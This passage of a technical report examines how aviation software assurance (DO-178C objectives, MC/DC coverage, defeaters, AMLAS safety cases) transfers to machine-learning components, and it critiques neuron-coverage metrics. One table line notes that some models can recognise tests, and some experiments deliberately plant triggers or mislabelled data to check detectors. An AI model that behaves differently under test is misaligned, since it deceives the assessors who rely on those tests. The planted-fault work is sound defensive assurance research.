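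A separate confidence argument gives reasons to trust this result, such as good planning and control over changes. Holloway made an early count for the project in *Making the Implicit Explicit*. Of the 71 objectives for Level A, he expected 21 to belong to the main argument, 36 to the confidence argument and 14 to the background. About half of the objectives therefore support safety only indirectly, by making certain mistakes less likely or easier to catch. These are worth copying only if machine-learning developers make comparable mistakes.

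The conclusion of the argument behind DO-178C concerns safety, but its main supports concern only correctness. Holloway and Graydon explain that the step from correctness to safety is legitimate because a separate process covers safety. DO-178C relies on this process but does not include it. In it, engineers analyse the aircraft's hazards, decide how critical the software is and make sure that its requirements include everything needed for safety. When software developers add requirements during design, they must send them back to the safety engineers for review.

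The standard relies just as heavily on sound system requirements. If these are bad, a team that follows DO-178C will faithfully implement bad requirements. Accident records suggest this is the main weakness. Rushby reports that essentially all failures of flight software came from improper requirements and none from programming errors. Daniels describes an Airbus A320 that ran off the runway at Warsaw after its software correctly followed requirements that were unsafe in circumstances nobody had foreseen. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, flight-control software again acted as designed, on false readings from a single sensor.

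Holloway and Graydon also observe that DO-178C assumes the documents developers submit as evidence are complete, but no objective specifically requires anyone to show that the requirements are complete. They also found the reasons behind individual objectives hard to recover. Members of the committee that wrote DO-178C generally agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary, but they agreed much less about why. In many places Holloway and Graydon could write only that meeting the listed objectives is sufficient, because the text gave no further reason. Someone adapting the standard has to guess the purpose of such an objective, and may guess only part of it. For one Level A testing objective, Rushby identifies three plausible purposes, and a substitute could easily serve only one.

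### Copying the objectives without their supports

Suppose a small company copies the Level D objectives for its own runway-sign reader and finds a sensible machine-learning counterpart for each one. It has no separate safety team, so the developers themselves write the requirement that the reader must find at least 95 per cent of signs. They collect data, train the model, pass the tests and meet every objective.

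Nobody has asked which signs the sign reader may miss. If most of the missed signs mark the entrance to a runway in use, the system is dangerous when it reads 95 per cent of signs and might still be dangerous at 99. An aircraft maker's safety engineers could have set a stricter requirement for those signs or insisted on a second way of warning the crew. The company's list has a counterpart for everything in the software standard, but it lacks the process that made the standard sufficient. Holloway and Graydon warn that DO-178C alone would work badly in any field where software developers usually write their own requirements.

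Machine learning also makes it harder to tell when developers have added a requirement. Someone labelling images may decide that a sign half hidden by snow does not count as a sign. That decision teaches the model to ignore such signs, so it has the effect of a requirement, but it may appear only in the instructions to the labellers. A literal adaptation of DO-178C would send new written requirements back to the safety engineers, but not the labelling instructions. Under the recovered argument, this is a gap because the safety engineers need to see every decision that changes what the system will do. A better checklist would have them review the labelling rules and the choice of data as well.

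### One objective taken apart

The same approach works on a single item, such as the objective that tests must cover the high-level requirements. Holloway and Wasson (2021), in *A Primer on Argument Assessment*, give a simple format for writing out an argument. In that format, the reasoning behind this objective might look like this:

> Believing
> the software will meet its high-level requirements in service
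>
> is justified by applying
> the rule that software which passes tests of every requirement will also handle untested inputs correctly
>
> to these premises
> every high-level requirement has at least one test
> the software passed all the tests

Holloway and Wasson would have a reviewer ask whether the argument has the proper form, whether its premises and reasoning are acceptable, and whether the argument as a whole justifies the confidence required. The runway-sign team could defend both premises. The rule is weaker because it depends on several further premises that the objective does not state.

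*Nothing is Certain but Doubt and Tests* (McDermid, 2014) examines a similar argument about testing under DO-178C and raises two doubts about it, concerning complex data dependencies and errors that appear only when the program runs. These doubts are sensible for written code, but a trained model calls for a different list of doubts.

| Unstated premise | Conventional program | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
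| The requirements settle the right output for every input | Often nearly true once the requirements are detailed | "Find 95 per cent of signs" leaves open which signs the model may miss |
| One test stands for many similar inputs | A reviewer can read the code to see which inputs it treats alike | Nobody can read this from the weights |
| The tester knows the right answer | The answer follows from a written requirement | The answer is usually a person's label, which may be wrong |
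| Repairing one failure leaves other test results valid | A programmer can often confine the change and repeat the affected tests | Retraining may change the output for any input |
| Behaviour in tests matches behaviour in service | Mostly true if the equipment and inputs are the same | Inputs may drift away from the training data, and some models can recognise tests |

Any of the five premises can be false even for a conventional program. The second is the most damaging for the sign reader, whose developers used at least one real test image per requirement. If a program contains a single rule for snowy weather, one well-chosen test of that rule may be quite informative, but one photograph of a sign in snow is little evidence of how a neural network will handle a different sign in heavier snow.

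Each weak premise suggests something to add to the checklist. Developers could state which errors are tolerable, justify the number and variety of test images for each requirement, have a second person check the labels, repeat all the tests after retraining and watch for changes in the inputs during use. The original objective remains useful, since a requirement with no test is a bad sign, but meeting the objective supports much less than it did for written code.

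This exercise would not reveal every problem with the sign reader. A pilot who trusts it too much may stop looking out of the window, and that danger would remain even if the sign reader met all its requirements. An analyst has to examine the step from meeting the requirements to being safe to find this danger, and that step lies outside this objective. Analysts therefore need to reconstruct the whole argument as well as take the items apart one at a time.

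### Searching for defeaters

Holloway and Wasson's format puts defeaters after the word "unless". The argument above might continue "unless all the test images came from the simulator that produced the training images". Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, compares defeaters to hazards. Engineers look systematically for ways a system could go wrong, and reviewers can do the same for each step of an argument. Rushby recommends this partly as a remedy for confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes.

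Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed eliminative argumentation, which bases the whole argument on this search. Developers gain confidence in a claim by finding reasons to doubt it and then removing them. These reasons, called defeaters, differ in what they attack. A rebutting defeater attacks the claim itself, as when the sign reader misses a sign during a trial on a real taxiway. An undermining defeater attacks the evidence, as when the test images have the wrong labels. An undercutting defeater attacks the reasoning. For example, the images and labels may all be correct, but success on simulated signs may be a poor predictor of success on real ones.

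Undercutting defeaters are the most useful for finding missing checklist items, because they can apply even when a team has completed every item on the list. Developers can report progress as a count, such as seven of nine defeaters removed, but the total includes only the defeaters that somebody proposed.

Assurance 2.0, which Rushby developed with Robin Bloomfield, combines the search for defeaters with stricter rules for reasoning. Rushby had already argued in 2015 that the steps connecting one claim to another should be deductive, so that the conclusion must be true if the supporting claims are. He gives the example of a component that is safe in the air, on the ground and in transition between the two. To conclude that the component is always safe, the author must add the claim that it has no other modes of operation, and a reviewer can then challenge that claim.

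The same rule would have helped with the later version of the runway-sign classifier. Its developers would have had to write that nothing beyond the six characteristics they specified affects whether the classifier finds a sign, because they could not otherwise conclude deductively that their images were adequate. Reading that sentence might well have prompted a reviewer, who would otherwise have seen only six reasonable requirements, to ask about real and simulated images. The reviewer would still have had to think of the seventh characteristic, and Rushby conceded in 2015 that nobody yet knew whether engineers could write large safety cases this way.

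### Overarching Properties in an aircraft lighting system

A group working with NASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration developed three Overarching Properties as a much shorter alternative to the usual list of objectives. Developers may choose how to argue that their system has these properties. Holloway and Graydon report that their reconstruction of DO-178C contributed to the first draft of the properties.

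The property Intent holds if the behaviour the developers defined is correct and complete with respect to the behaviour people want. Correctness holds if the system does what the developers defined, under foreseeable operating conditions. Innocuity holds if any part of the system that the defined behaviour does not require has no unacceptable effect. Intent directly covers whether the requirements are the right ones, which DO-178C leaves to a separate process.

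In *ML meets aerospace*, Luettig, Akhiat and Daw applied the properties to ADIMA, an experimental system that identifies which lights are connected to an aircraft's computers. It measures the voltage across a light at several currents, and a small neural network infers the light's colour from the resulting curve. A second network checks whether the curve resembles the training data. ADIMA could control cabin lighting, where a failure has little effect on safety, or emergency lighting, where the standards are strictest. If ADIMA mistook another device for a light and sent it commands, it could start a fire.

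The colour classifier scored perfectly on the training and validation data, which came from 20 lights of each of four colours, measured 20 times each. It was right 83.3 per cent of the time on artificially aged lights. It assigned every motor and every empty socket to one of the four colours, usually with complete confidence. The second network detected the motors and empty sockets, so the developers used it to screen out such inputs before they reached the classifier.

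Luettig and colleagues compared their development work on ADIMA with the objectives in EASA's guidance at the time and found the process similar to working with DO-178C. This gave them a record of which objectives they had met, which they had not and which did not apply. They also wrote an argument for the three Overarching Properties, which exposed several defeaters. They could not show that they had listed all the relevant operating conditions, or that their data represented those conditions. They had no guidelines for identifying every kind of device someone might plug in and no accepted measure of when they had enough test data. They were also unsure whether they had found every source of unintended behaviour.

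Most of these defeaters are doubts about whether some list is complete. Writing the argument showed where the system's safety depended on these lists, though it did not complete them. Knowing this is more useful than having a tick beside an objective to define the operating conditions.

A further test included a different type of green light whose electrical behaviour resembled that of a blue one. The classifier confused the two colours, and the second network raised no alarm because the curve looked like that of an ordinary blue light. The general doubt about unlisted devices covers this failure, but it would not have led anyone to look for that particular light.

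The published argument also seems to omit a defeater. Part of its support for the claim that the data are representative is that the developers divided them at random, with 80 per cent for training and 20 per cent for validation. If they divided individual measurements, as their description suggests, almost every light would have had some of its 20 measurements in each part. The perfect validation score would then be for lights that were also used in training, so it would be weaker evidence about new lights of the same colour. A better test would keep all the measurements of some lights out of training.

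### How much a search misses and when it can stop

The trials by Graydon and Kelly and by Luettig and colleagues show that people can find important omissions by examining an argument, but neither trial measured what share of the omissions the reviewers found. To measure that, researchers would need an argument with known defeaters and reviewers who had not been shown those defeaters. The Common Criteria trial gives some idea of how often criticisms are false alarms, since Graydon rejected three in ten of his own when he checked them against the standard.

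Language models can propose more defeaters with little effort. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2024) tried this in *CoDefeater* on safety arguments for two systems. The models found defeaters that analysts already knew about and proposed feasible new ones. This is encouraging, and current models are much more capable. But a comparison with known defeaters measures completeness only relative to the analysts' list. People would also have to check the new proposals, as Graydon checked his own.

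Running several models, or one model many times, may still leave omissions. If a failure class is missing from the published literature, it may also be missing from the output of every model trained on that literature. The outputs could then match and all be wrong, as with the pedestrian detectors trained on the same data. Models are more useful for adding defeaters to a review than for showing that none remain.

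Running out of ideas is a poor reason to stop looking for defeaters if only one or two people were looking. The stopping rule that Graydon and Kelly use is more defensible, because it makes reviewers compare the effort of looking further with the risk that remains. But the remaining risk includes defeaters that nobody has found, so reviewers must estimate the effect of problems they don't know about. Assurance 2.0 sets a higher standard, under which reviewers should be sure that they have considered everything relevant and that no new information would change the decision. That is a good aim, but reviewers cannot confirm that they have met it by inspecting the argument, for the same reason that they cannot confirm that a checklist is absolutely complete by inspecting it.

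Quantifying the known doubts can show that it is too early to stop. Rushby considers an argument that depends on ten pieces of evidence. If a reviewer is 95 per cent sure of each, adding up the doubts leaves 50 per cent confidence in the conclusion, and multiplying the probabilities leaves 60 per cent. Rushby regards both methods as crude and too pessimistic, but they can still show a team that several small doubts add up to a large one. A high score would be less informative, because neither calculation includes unwritten premises.

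Rushby is more concerned that an argument written for a single system may have few reviewers beyond its developers and the regulator. He recommends writing future editions of standards such as DO-178C as argument templates, which a whole committee can examine and developers can then adapt. For a machine-learning checklist, this would mean publishing each objective with the reasons for it. A team could then stop looking for defeaters when it has answered every one that would change its decision and further review no longer seems worth the effort. It could reopen the argument when the system, its data or its surroundings change.

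## Code coverage and its neural-network substitutes

Reconstructing the argument behind a checklist can show what an objective was for, but it takes an experiment to find out whether a replacement serves the same purpose. Structural coverage, the share of a program's code that its tests execute, is a good example because researchers have proposed many measures to replace it for neural networks and have tested several of them.

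### What structural coverage is for

Under DO-178C, engineers write tests from the requirements, run them, and then look for code that the tests never reached. Holloway stresses in *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case* that this last step is an analysis of the tests, not another kind of testing. If the tests have reached enough of the code, engineers don't have to write more tests.

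Structural coverage can expose untested code, missing requirements and unintended functions. Suppose the program around a runway-sign reader contains a branch that silences the alerts when a maintenance switch is on, and no test has run that branch. The testers may have overlooked a requirement about the switch, in which case they add a test. The switch may be a sensible feature missing from the requirements, in which case somebody has to add it to them. Or a programmer may have copied the branch from an earlier project by accident, in which case it should be removed.

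Engineers are not supposed to close a coverage gap by reading the untested branch and writing a test to match, because such a test would only confirm that the code does what it does. It also could not reveal an unimplemented requirement, since there would be no code to read.

The standard requires more coverage for more critical software. Level D requires none, and Level C requires statement coverage, which means the tests run every statement at least once. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001), in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, show how weak statement coverage is, using a program that should divide z by x if x is greater than 1 and y is 0. A test with x = 2 and y = 0 runs the division, but would also run it if the programmer had typed "or" instead of "and". Level B adds decision coverage, which means the tests make every decision come out both true and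 false.

### Modified condition/decision coverage

Level A requires modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. A decision is a logical expression such as "A and (B or C)", and its conditions are A, B and C. The tests must make each decision evaluate to both true and false, give each condition both values, and show that each condition can change the outcome on its own.

Imagine that a more advanced sign reader applies the brakes if the aircraft is taxiing (A) and either the camera has found a no-entry sign (B) or the control tower has sent a stop signal (C). Four tests are enough:

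| Test | A | B | C | A and (B or C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | true |
| 2 | false | true | false | false |
| 3 | true | false | false | false |
| 4 | true | false | true | true |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, and the outcome changes, so this pair isolates A. Tests 1 and 3 isolate B, and tests 3 and 4 isolate C.

A decision with n conditions generally needs at least n + 1 tests for MC/DC, whereas trying every combination takes 2ⁿ. With three conditions, MC/DC only reduces the number of tests from eight to four, but Hayhurst and colleagues cite aircraft software with more than 36 conditions in one decision. With 36, MC/DC needs about 37 tests, while trying every combination would take almost 22 years at 100 tests per second.

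The four tests would catch many mistakes. If the programmer had typed "A and B and C", test 1 would come out false instead of true. The tests would not catch "A and (B xor C)", where "xor" means one or the other but not both, because that expression gives the right answer in all four. The tests also satisfy MC/DC for this faulty code. The brakes would fail only when the camera saw a no-entry sign and the tower sent a stop signal at the same time. Even for ordinary code, full coverage does not show that the code is correct.

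### Why code coverage tells little about a network

The program that runs a neural network is simple arithmetic with few branches, so nearly every input runs the same lines. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) measured this on 15 networks that classified handwritten digits, photographs, PDF files and Android apps or steered a car. For every network, ten randomly chosen inputs ran all the lines of code.

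If someone replaced all the trained weights with random numbers, the same tests would run the same lines and coverage would stay at 100 per cent, although the network would no longer recognise anything. Coverage also fails to reveal unintended functions. If training had taught the sign reader to ignore any sign with a sticker on it, that behaviour would be in the weights, and there would be no unreached line of code for an engineer to notice.

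Code coverage is still worth measuring for the ordinary software around the network, such as the code that crops and resizes camera images, but developers need something else for the network itself. The runway-sign team could avoid this problem at level D. For higher levels, Dmitriev and colleagues listed neuron coverage as a possible remedy, but noted that someone would still have to analyse its dependability and match it to the levels.

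### Neuron coverage and its variants

A neuron is a small unit of the network that combines its inputs into one number, its activation. Pei and colleagues proposed counting how many neurons the tests activate. For a set of tests T and a threshold t, neuron coverage is

NC(T, t) = (number of neurons whose activation exceeds t for at least one input in T) / (total number of neurons)

Most later variants, which Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, review and compare, use more information about each neuron. Several of them record the range of its activations on the training data and check where the test activations fall. An invented layer of four neurons and a test set of two images show how they work:

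| Neuron | Image 1 | Image 2 | Range in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 to 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.0 to 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.0 to 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 to 0.4 |

| Measure | What the tests have to reach | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, t = 0.5 | An activation above 0.5 in each neuron | 2/4 = 50% |
| k-multisection coverage, k = 2 | Both halves of each neuron's training range | 5/8 = 63% |
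| Strong activation coverage | A value above each neuron's training range | 1/4 = 25% |
| Boundary coverage | Values above and below each training range | 1/8 = 13% |
| Top-k coverage, k = 1 | Each neuron being the most active in its layer | 1/4 = 25% |

The same two images score anywhere from 13 to 63 per cent. Plain neuron coverage would fall from 75 to 25 per cent if the threshold rose from 0.25 to 0.75. An engineer whose tests miss a statement knows what full coverage would mean, but nobody has a comparable reason to choose one threshold over another.

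In *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks*, Sun, Huang and colleagues modelled four criteria on MC/DC. One of them, sign-sign coverage, applies to pairs of neurons in adjacent layers. The tests cover a pair if they include two inputs between which both neurons change sign while every other neuron in the earlier layer keeps its sign. This copies MC/DC's idea of isolating one condition at a time. But an engineer usually can't compare the sign of a neuron with a requirement, the way they can compare a condition such as "the aircraft is taxiing".

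### Experiments on the substitutes

Pei and colleagues found that the ten inputs that ran all the code activated between 0.3 and 33 per cent of the neurons, depending on the network. They also offered some evidence that neuron coverage responds to variety in the inputs. In a digit classifier with 268 neurons, two images of the same digit shared 74 active neurons on average, while images of different digits shared only 46.

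Pursuing neuron coverage may not help to find faults. Pei and colleagues' tool, DeepXplore, alters images until similar networks disagree about them, and it can also try to activate new neurons as it goes. In three comparisons on handwritten digits, the search found 2,394 disagreements without the coverage goal and 2,114 with it, about 12 per cent fewer. Pei and colleagues reply that the coverage goal produces more diverse failures instead of many with one cause. Their measure of diversity, the average difference in pixels between an altered image and its original, did rise in all three comparisons. However, they did not count causes, and a heavily altered image can fail for the same reason as a lightly altered one.

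High scores are also easy to get. Starting from nine images, DeepXplore reached full neuron coverage of each digit network in under eight seconds, after its developers excluded the layers that were hardest to activate. Goodloe, in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, calls such coverage easy to achieve "but not very meaningful either". *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) reports that failures can still occur after the tests have activated every neuron.

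*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) offers an explanation for the early successes. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make the model get it wrong. The finer coverage measures divide a network's possible activations into many small cells. In preliminary experiments, adversarial examples were spread throughout these cells, while natural inputs were sparse. A tool that searches for adversarial examples will therefore find failures almost wherever it looks. Earlier work attributed its success to high coverage, but the adversarial search was probably responsible.

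Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, tested the idea on a larger scale. They took eight networks for digits, small photographs and steering, ranging from 478 neurons to more than 560,000. They then added a term to two standard attack algorithms that pushed them to activate more neurons, and generated 2,095 test sets with over 200,000 images. In 64 results, they looked for a relationship between neuron coverage and three qualities of a test set:

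| Quality of the test set | Strong positive correlation | Negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Finds defects | 2 | 33 |
| Contains natural-looking images | 1 | 44 |
| Produces a balanced mix of outputs | 3 | 21 |

The result for natural-looking images may matter most for safety, because developers who pursue a higher coverage score tend to end up with less natural images, which reveal less about what a camera will see on a taxiway. However, Harel-Canada and colleagues counted a successful adversarial attack as a defect, so their study does not show how coverage relates to failures from other causes, such as missing training data.

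The study by Ren and colleagues, published in October 2026, examines language models, including BERT, T5 and Llama-2. Adding error-causing inputs to a test set usually raises coverage, but adding any new inputs may also raise it, and earlier work had often confused the two effects. To separate them in the classification tasks, Ren and colleagues started with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and made two altered versions of the set, one with changes that caused errors and one with harmless changes. In models of Llama-2's type, the harmless texts raised boundary coverage by 21.6 percentage points and the error-causing texts raised it by 22.1. Across all the measures and model types, the error-causing texts raised coverage by an average of about 0.3 points more than the harmless ones. Some of these differences were statistically significant, but an assessor could hardly tell from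 the size of a rise in coverage whether the new tests had exposed any errors.

Newer measures also have problems. Neural Coverage (NLC), proposed in 2023, uses the variance of each neuron's activations and how the neurons vary together instead of thresholds. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) point out in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that adding tests can lower the score. If two tests produce activations of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding tests that produce +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, although the original tests are still included.

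NLC's designers suggested ignoring any test that would lower the score, but the score then depends on the order in which the tests run. If the tests with +5 and −5 run first, the method keeps all four tests and ends at 62.5. If they run last, it ignores them and stays at 100. Kim and colleagues found that test order could lower real scores by up to 10.42 per cent. NLC also has no maximum, so developers can't express it as a percentage or use it to decide when they have tested enough. These are serious faults in a checklist item, since a team could improve its score by deleting or reordering tests.

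### Replies and better alternatives

Supporters can cite the other half of the results from Ren and colleagues, who compared coverage with how widely the test inputs were spread and how evenly they represented the categories. Coverage tracked the spread in 26 of 33 configurations and the balance in 30, so a low score might indicate that a team's tests are too much alike. But Kim and colleagues caution against treating coverage and diversity as the same thing, and a team can often check the balance of categories more easily by counting labels.

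A better reply is that many of these experiments tested the wrong use of coverage. DeepXplore and Harel-Canada and colleagues used it as a target for generating tests, whereas DO-178C uses it to examine tests that engineers have already written from requirements. Harel-Canada and colleagues accept part of this point, since they warn mainly against making neuron coverage the objective of test generation and don't call it useless. The reply is weaker against the comparison of harmless and error-causing texts, because those researchers built the test sets first and measured coverage afterwards.

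Code coverage may not deserve its reputation either. Harel-Canada and colleagues cite research on conventional software that found no good correlation between code coverage and finding defects. Daniels cites an analysis of aircraft code that found similar anomaly rates at Levels A and B, which suggests the same, since MC/DC is one of the things Level A adds. This is a fair argument against holding the neural-network substitute to a higher standard than the original. But code coverage is useful even without that correlation. An engineer can read an unreached branch and work out why it is there. The substitute lacks this follow-up step as well as a reliable measurement, because there is usually nothing comparable to read for an inactive neuron and no requirement to trace it to.

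Some alternatives look more promising. *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing* (Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues, 2020) concentrates on the neurons that matter most to the network's decisions and reports that this helps judge how varied a test set is. *NPC* (2022), short for neuron path coverage, argues that it is unknown whether activating one more neuron triggers a new kind of decision, and tries to follow the network's decision logic instead. In the language-model study, a measure based on causal links between neurons rose slightly but significantly more for error-causing texts than for harmless ones in all three model types.

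Input domain coverage measures the test inputs instead of the neurons. It uses a second network to compress the inputs into a few features, then checks how many combinations of those features the tests include. According to Kim and colleagues, this measure correlates strongly with fault detection. It also suits the original purpose of code coverage better, because a missing combination may correspond to something a tester can photograph.

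Even a much better measure would miss some gaps if it depended on what the network or its data already contained. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) argues that high neuron coverage may only mean that the test set shares the training set's biases. Suppose the sign reader has no neuron for weathered signs because its training images contained none. A test set without weathered signs can still activate every neuron. Input domain coverage would have the same problem if the second network had learned its features from the same images.

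### Planting faults to test a carried-over item

These studies mostly test whether coverage correlates with something desirable, but an assessor deciding whether to accept it on a checklist needs to know whether it serves the same purpose as the item it replaces. Assessors can test this directly for any carried-over item by naming the faults that the original item was meant to expose, planting faults of that kind in the new system, and measuring how often the substitute finds them.

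For structural coverage and the sign reader, the experiment might look like this:

| What code coverage should expose | Fault to plant | What a good substitute would do |
|---|---|---|
| Untested code | Take every snow image out of the test set | Fall further than when the same number of random images is missing |
| Missing requirements | Train the model to read a temporary sign that no requirement mentions | Point to learned behaviour that the tests never exercised |
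| Unintended functions | Train the model to ignore signs with a yellow sticker | Give a visibly different report from that of a clean model |

The people reading the coverage reports must examine both clean models and models with a planted fault, without knowing which are which. Suppose they examine 20 models with the sticker fault and 20 without it, and raise an alarm for 12 of the faulty models and 11 of the clean ones. The substitute detected 60 per cent of the planted faults, but it barely distinguishes faulty models from clean ones, because it also raised false alarms on 55 per cent of the clean models. Even a perfect result on the 20 faulty models would leave some doubt, because a method that misses up to 14 per cent of such faults would still find all 20 at least one time in twenty.

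Assessors should run the same experiment on the original item where they can. If they plant an unexecuted branch in an ordinary program, a working statement-coverage tool will report it every time, so the substitute has a high standard to meet for that fault. The standard would be lower for faults such as the mistyped "xor", which MC/DC itself can miss. *A Practical Approach To Modified Condition/decision Coverage* includes an analysis of the types of error that MC/DC should catch, which would be a sensible starting point for choosing faults.

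In 2017, Pei and colleagues relabelled 30 per cent of the nines in a training set as ones, then trained one network on the altered data and another on the original. Their tool, DeepXplore, generated images that the clean network classified as nines and the other as ones. By looking for training images similar to these, the researchers identified 95.6 per cent of the mislabelled images. The experiment shows that planting faults in training data is practical, but not that neuron coverage would have found them, because the method relied on comparison with a clean network, which a developer with bad data would not normally have.

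The same procedure would work for other items. If a checklist replaces code review with a review of training images, assessors can deliberately mislabel 100 of the images and count how many the reviewers notice. If it accepts several differently designed models as protection against error, assessors can train the models on shared data that contains no wheelchair users and check whether the models ever disagree about a wheelchair user.

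The value of a planted-fault experiment is limited by the choice of faults. Assessors who have misunderstood what an objective was for will plant the wrong ones, and artificial faults may be easier to find than those that arise by accident. Passing the test also supports only the checklist item under test, not the checklist as a whole.

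## What AMLAS covers and what it assumes

A planted-fault experiment can show whether one objective is effective, but judging a whole checklist also requires the argument that connects its items. Holloway and Graydon had to reconstruct that argument for DO-178C. AMLAS, the University of York's safety-case method, includes an explicit argument, so a reader can find each step that holds only if some list is complete.

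### Where AMLAS came from

AMLAS takes the form of its argument from earlier work on software safety cases. Picardi, Paterson and colleagues published a forerunner of the method in 2020, in *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems*. They drew it in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that breaks a claim into smaller claims until evidence can support each one. They took "assurance claim points", which mark where a safety case must give separate reasons to trust a piece of evidence, from a 2011 paper. The rule that requirements must keep their original intent as developers make them more detailed came from a 2013 paper. These ideas transfer easily to machine learning because they concern arguments rather than code.

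The machine-learning content comes mostly from a survey of research. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) divides the life of a model into data management, learning, verification and deployment, and lists the properties each stage's output should have. Data, for example, should be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), an updated description of AMLAS, calls this survey AMLAS's "initial basis". Picardi and colleagues also consulted engineers who were building machine learning for safety-related tasks, and put a requirements stage at the beginning. AMLAS later added a scoping stage before that.

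Because of this origin, AMLAS has items on training data that Salay and Czarnecki had to devise when they adapted ISO 26262. But its origin also tied the list to the topics researchers had chosen to study. Ashmore and colleagues found few methods for making sure that data are accurate, which they suggest may reflect how often researchers use the same ready-made data sets. The survey would not have included a class of failure that nobody had published on.

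### The six stages

| Stage | Input | Activity | Output | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Safety requirements for the whole system; descriptions of the system, its surroundings and the component | Decide which requirements apply to the component | Requirements allocated to the component | The component meets its allocated requirements in the defined environment |
| 2. Requirements | Allocated requirements | Turn them into measurable requirements for a model and validate these | Machine-learning safety requirements | The new requirements are a valid development of the allocated ones, and the model meets them |
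| 3. Data | Machine-learning safety requirements | Specify, gather and check data | Separate data for development, internal tests and verification | The data are sufficient |
| 4. Learning | Machine-learning safety requirements; development and internal test data | Train candidate models, test them and choose one | Model and development log | The development of the model is sufficient |
| 5. Verification | Model, its requirements and the verification data | Test the model independently or prove properties of it | Verification results and log | The model meets each requirement |
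| 6. Deployment | Model; descriptions of the system, its surroundings and its hardware | Record assumptions, test the installed model and plan monitoring | Assumptions log and integration test results | The installed component still meets its allocated requirements |

Developers repeat stages as needed, for example by collecting more data after a failed test. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies AMLAS to a pedestrian emergency-braking system, counts 34 pieces of safety evidence that the process produces. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy at York offers a prototype tool that assembles the safety case as developers supply these pieces and shows what remains. A team can complete AMLAS and still have gaps in its requirements, data and tests.

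### Requirements handed down from the whole system

Paterson and colleagues follow a camera-based detector of stop signs for a self-driving car through all six stages. Engineers first decide how many stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles, perhaps by comparison with a careful human driver. They then work out what the detector must achieve, given how many signs the car will pass, how many video frames will show each sign and how much distance the car needs to stop. This leads to three safety requirements:

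- The detector finds any stop sign, in its correct location, in 95 per cent of frames where one is within 80 metres.
- The chance of reporting a stop sign that isn't there is below 1 per cent in each frame.
- The detector places signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

The argument depends on this list being complete, but the list comes from a hazard analysis of the whole car, which AMLAS assumes is correct. Paterson and colleagues add that engineers need a complete description of the operating environment to derive appropriate behaviour, and that researchers are still working out how to assure that such a description is complete.

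Even a precise requirement can leave something out. Suppose the detector finds 19 of every 20 stop signs in every frame where they appear, but never finds the twentieth, which is badly faded. If each sign appears in the same number of frames, the detector is right in 95 per cent of them, but the car will drive through one stop sign in 20. The 95 per cent may have been meant to apply to each sign separately, but a test team that pooled its frames would miss the problem.

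The assumption has already failed in one project. A team applied AMLAS to a system that helps to diagnose prostate cancer, and new hazards emerged during deployment. In one, the system correctly detects cancer but marks too little of it on the map of the tissue. A test that only counted correct diagnoses would record this as a success. The team had to re-examine its hazard analysis, as intended under AMLAS. The 2021 guidance by Hawkins and colleagues requires developers to analyse the model's outputs for new failure modes and report them to the system's safety engineers. This makes the assumption easier to correct, but only after someone notices the hazard.

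The guidance also lets engineers demand less of a component if a person can step in when it fails, provided they consider how much that person might over-trust it. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), York's approach to safety cases for whole AI systems, adds that staff may not feel safe disagreeing with an AI's decision. A hazard analysis that relies on human oversight should therefore include evidence about the workplace as well as the person.

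### Turning safety requirements into model requirements

In the second stage, developers restate the requirements in terms they can measure on a model. Picardi and colleagues say the new requirements must be complete with respect to the original ones and the defined operating conditions. Under AMLAS, the evidence for this can be an expert review or a simulation of a system that obeys the new requirements.

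For the stop-sign detector, Paterson and colleagues replace all three safety requirements with a single score, mean average precision, which must be at least 0.90. The score runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many signs the detector finds, how many of its detections are correct and how well its boxes fit the signs. A detector can reach 0.90 without meeting the first safety requirement, which is to find the sign in 95 of every 100 frames. Suppose it finds the sign in only 90 of every 100, with well-fitting boxes and no false alarms. For a single type of sign, the score is the area under a curve of precision against the share of signs found, which here is 1 × 0.90 = 0.90.

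The proposed justification for the third requirement also seems to have the implication backwards. It would show that a box that fits too badly to meet the required score also breaks the 1.2-metre limit. For safety, developers need to show that any detector that breaks the 1.2-metre limit also misses the required score. Otherwise, a model could pass while putting signs in the wrong place.

These faults are in an illustration, and the method includes ways to catch them. Simulating the 90-in-100 detector would soon show that it misses too many signs. Developers can also test the original requirements directly, as Paterson and colleagues do for missed signs and false alarms when choosing between candidate models. Still, the example shows that a translation can look reasonable but lose part of a requirement, even when experts in the method write it.

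### Data and model learning

The detector must also reach its score in varied conditions, so Paterson and colleagues list six features of the environment: rain, fog, glare angle, ambient light, how much of the sign is hidden and how damaged it is. Rain, fog and glare angle have four levels each, and the others have three. The data must represent each viable combination, up to a maximum of 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 for each type of sign.

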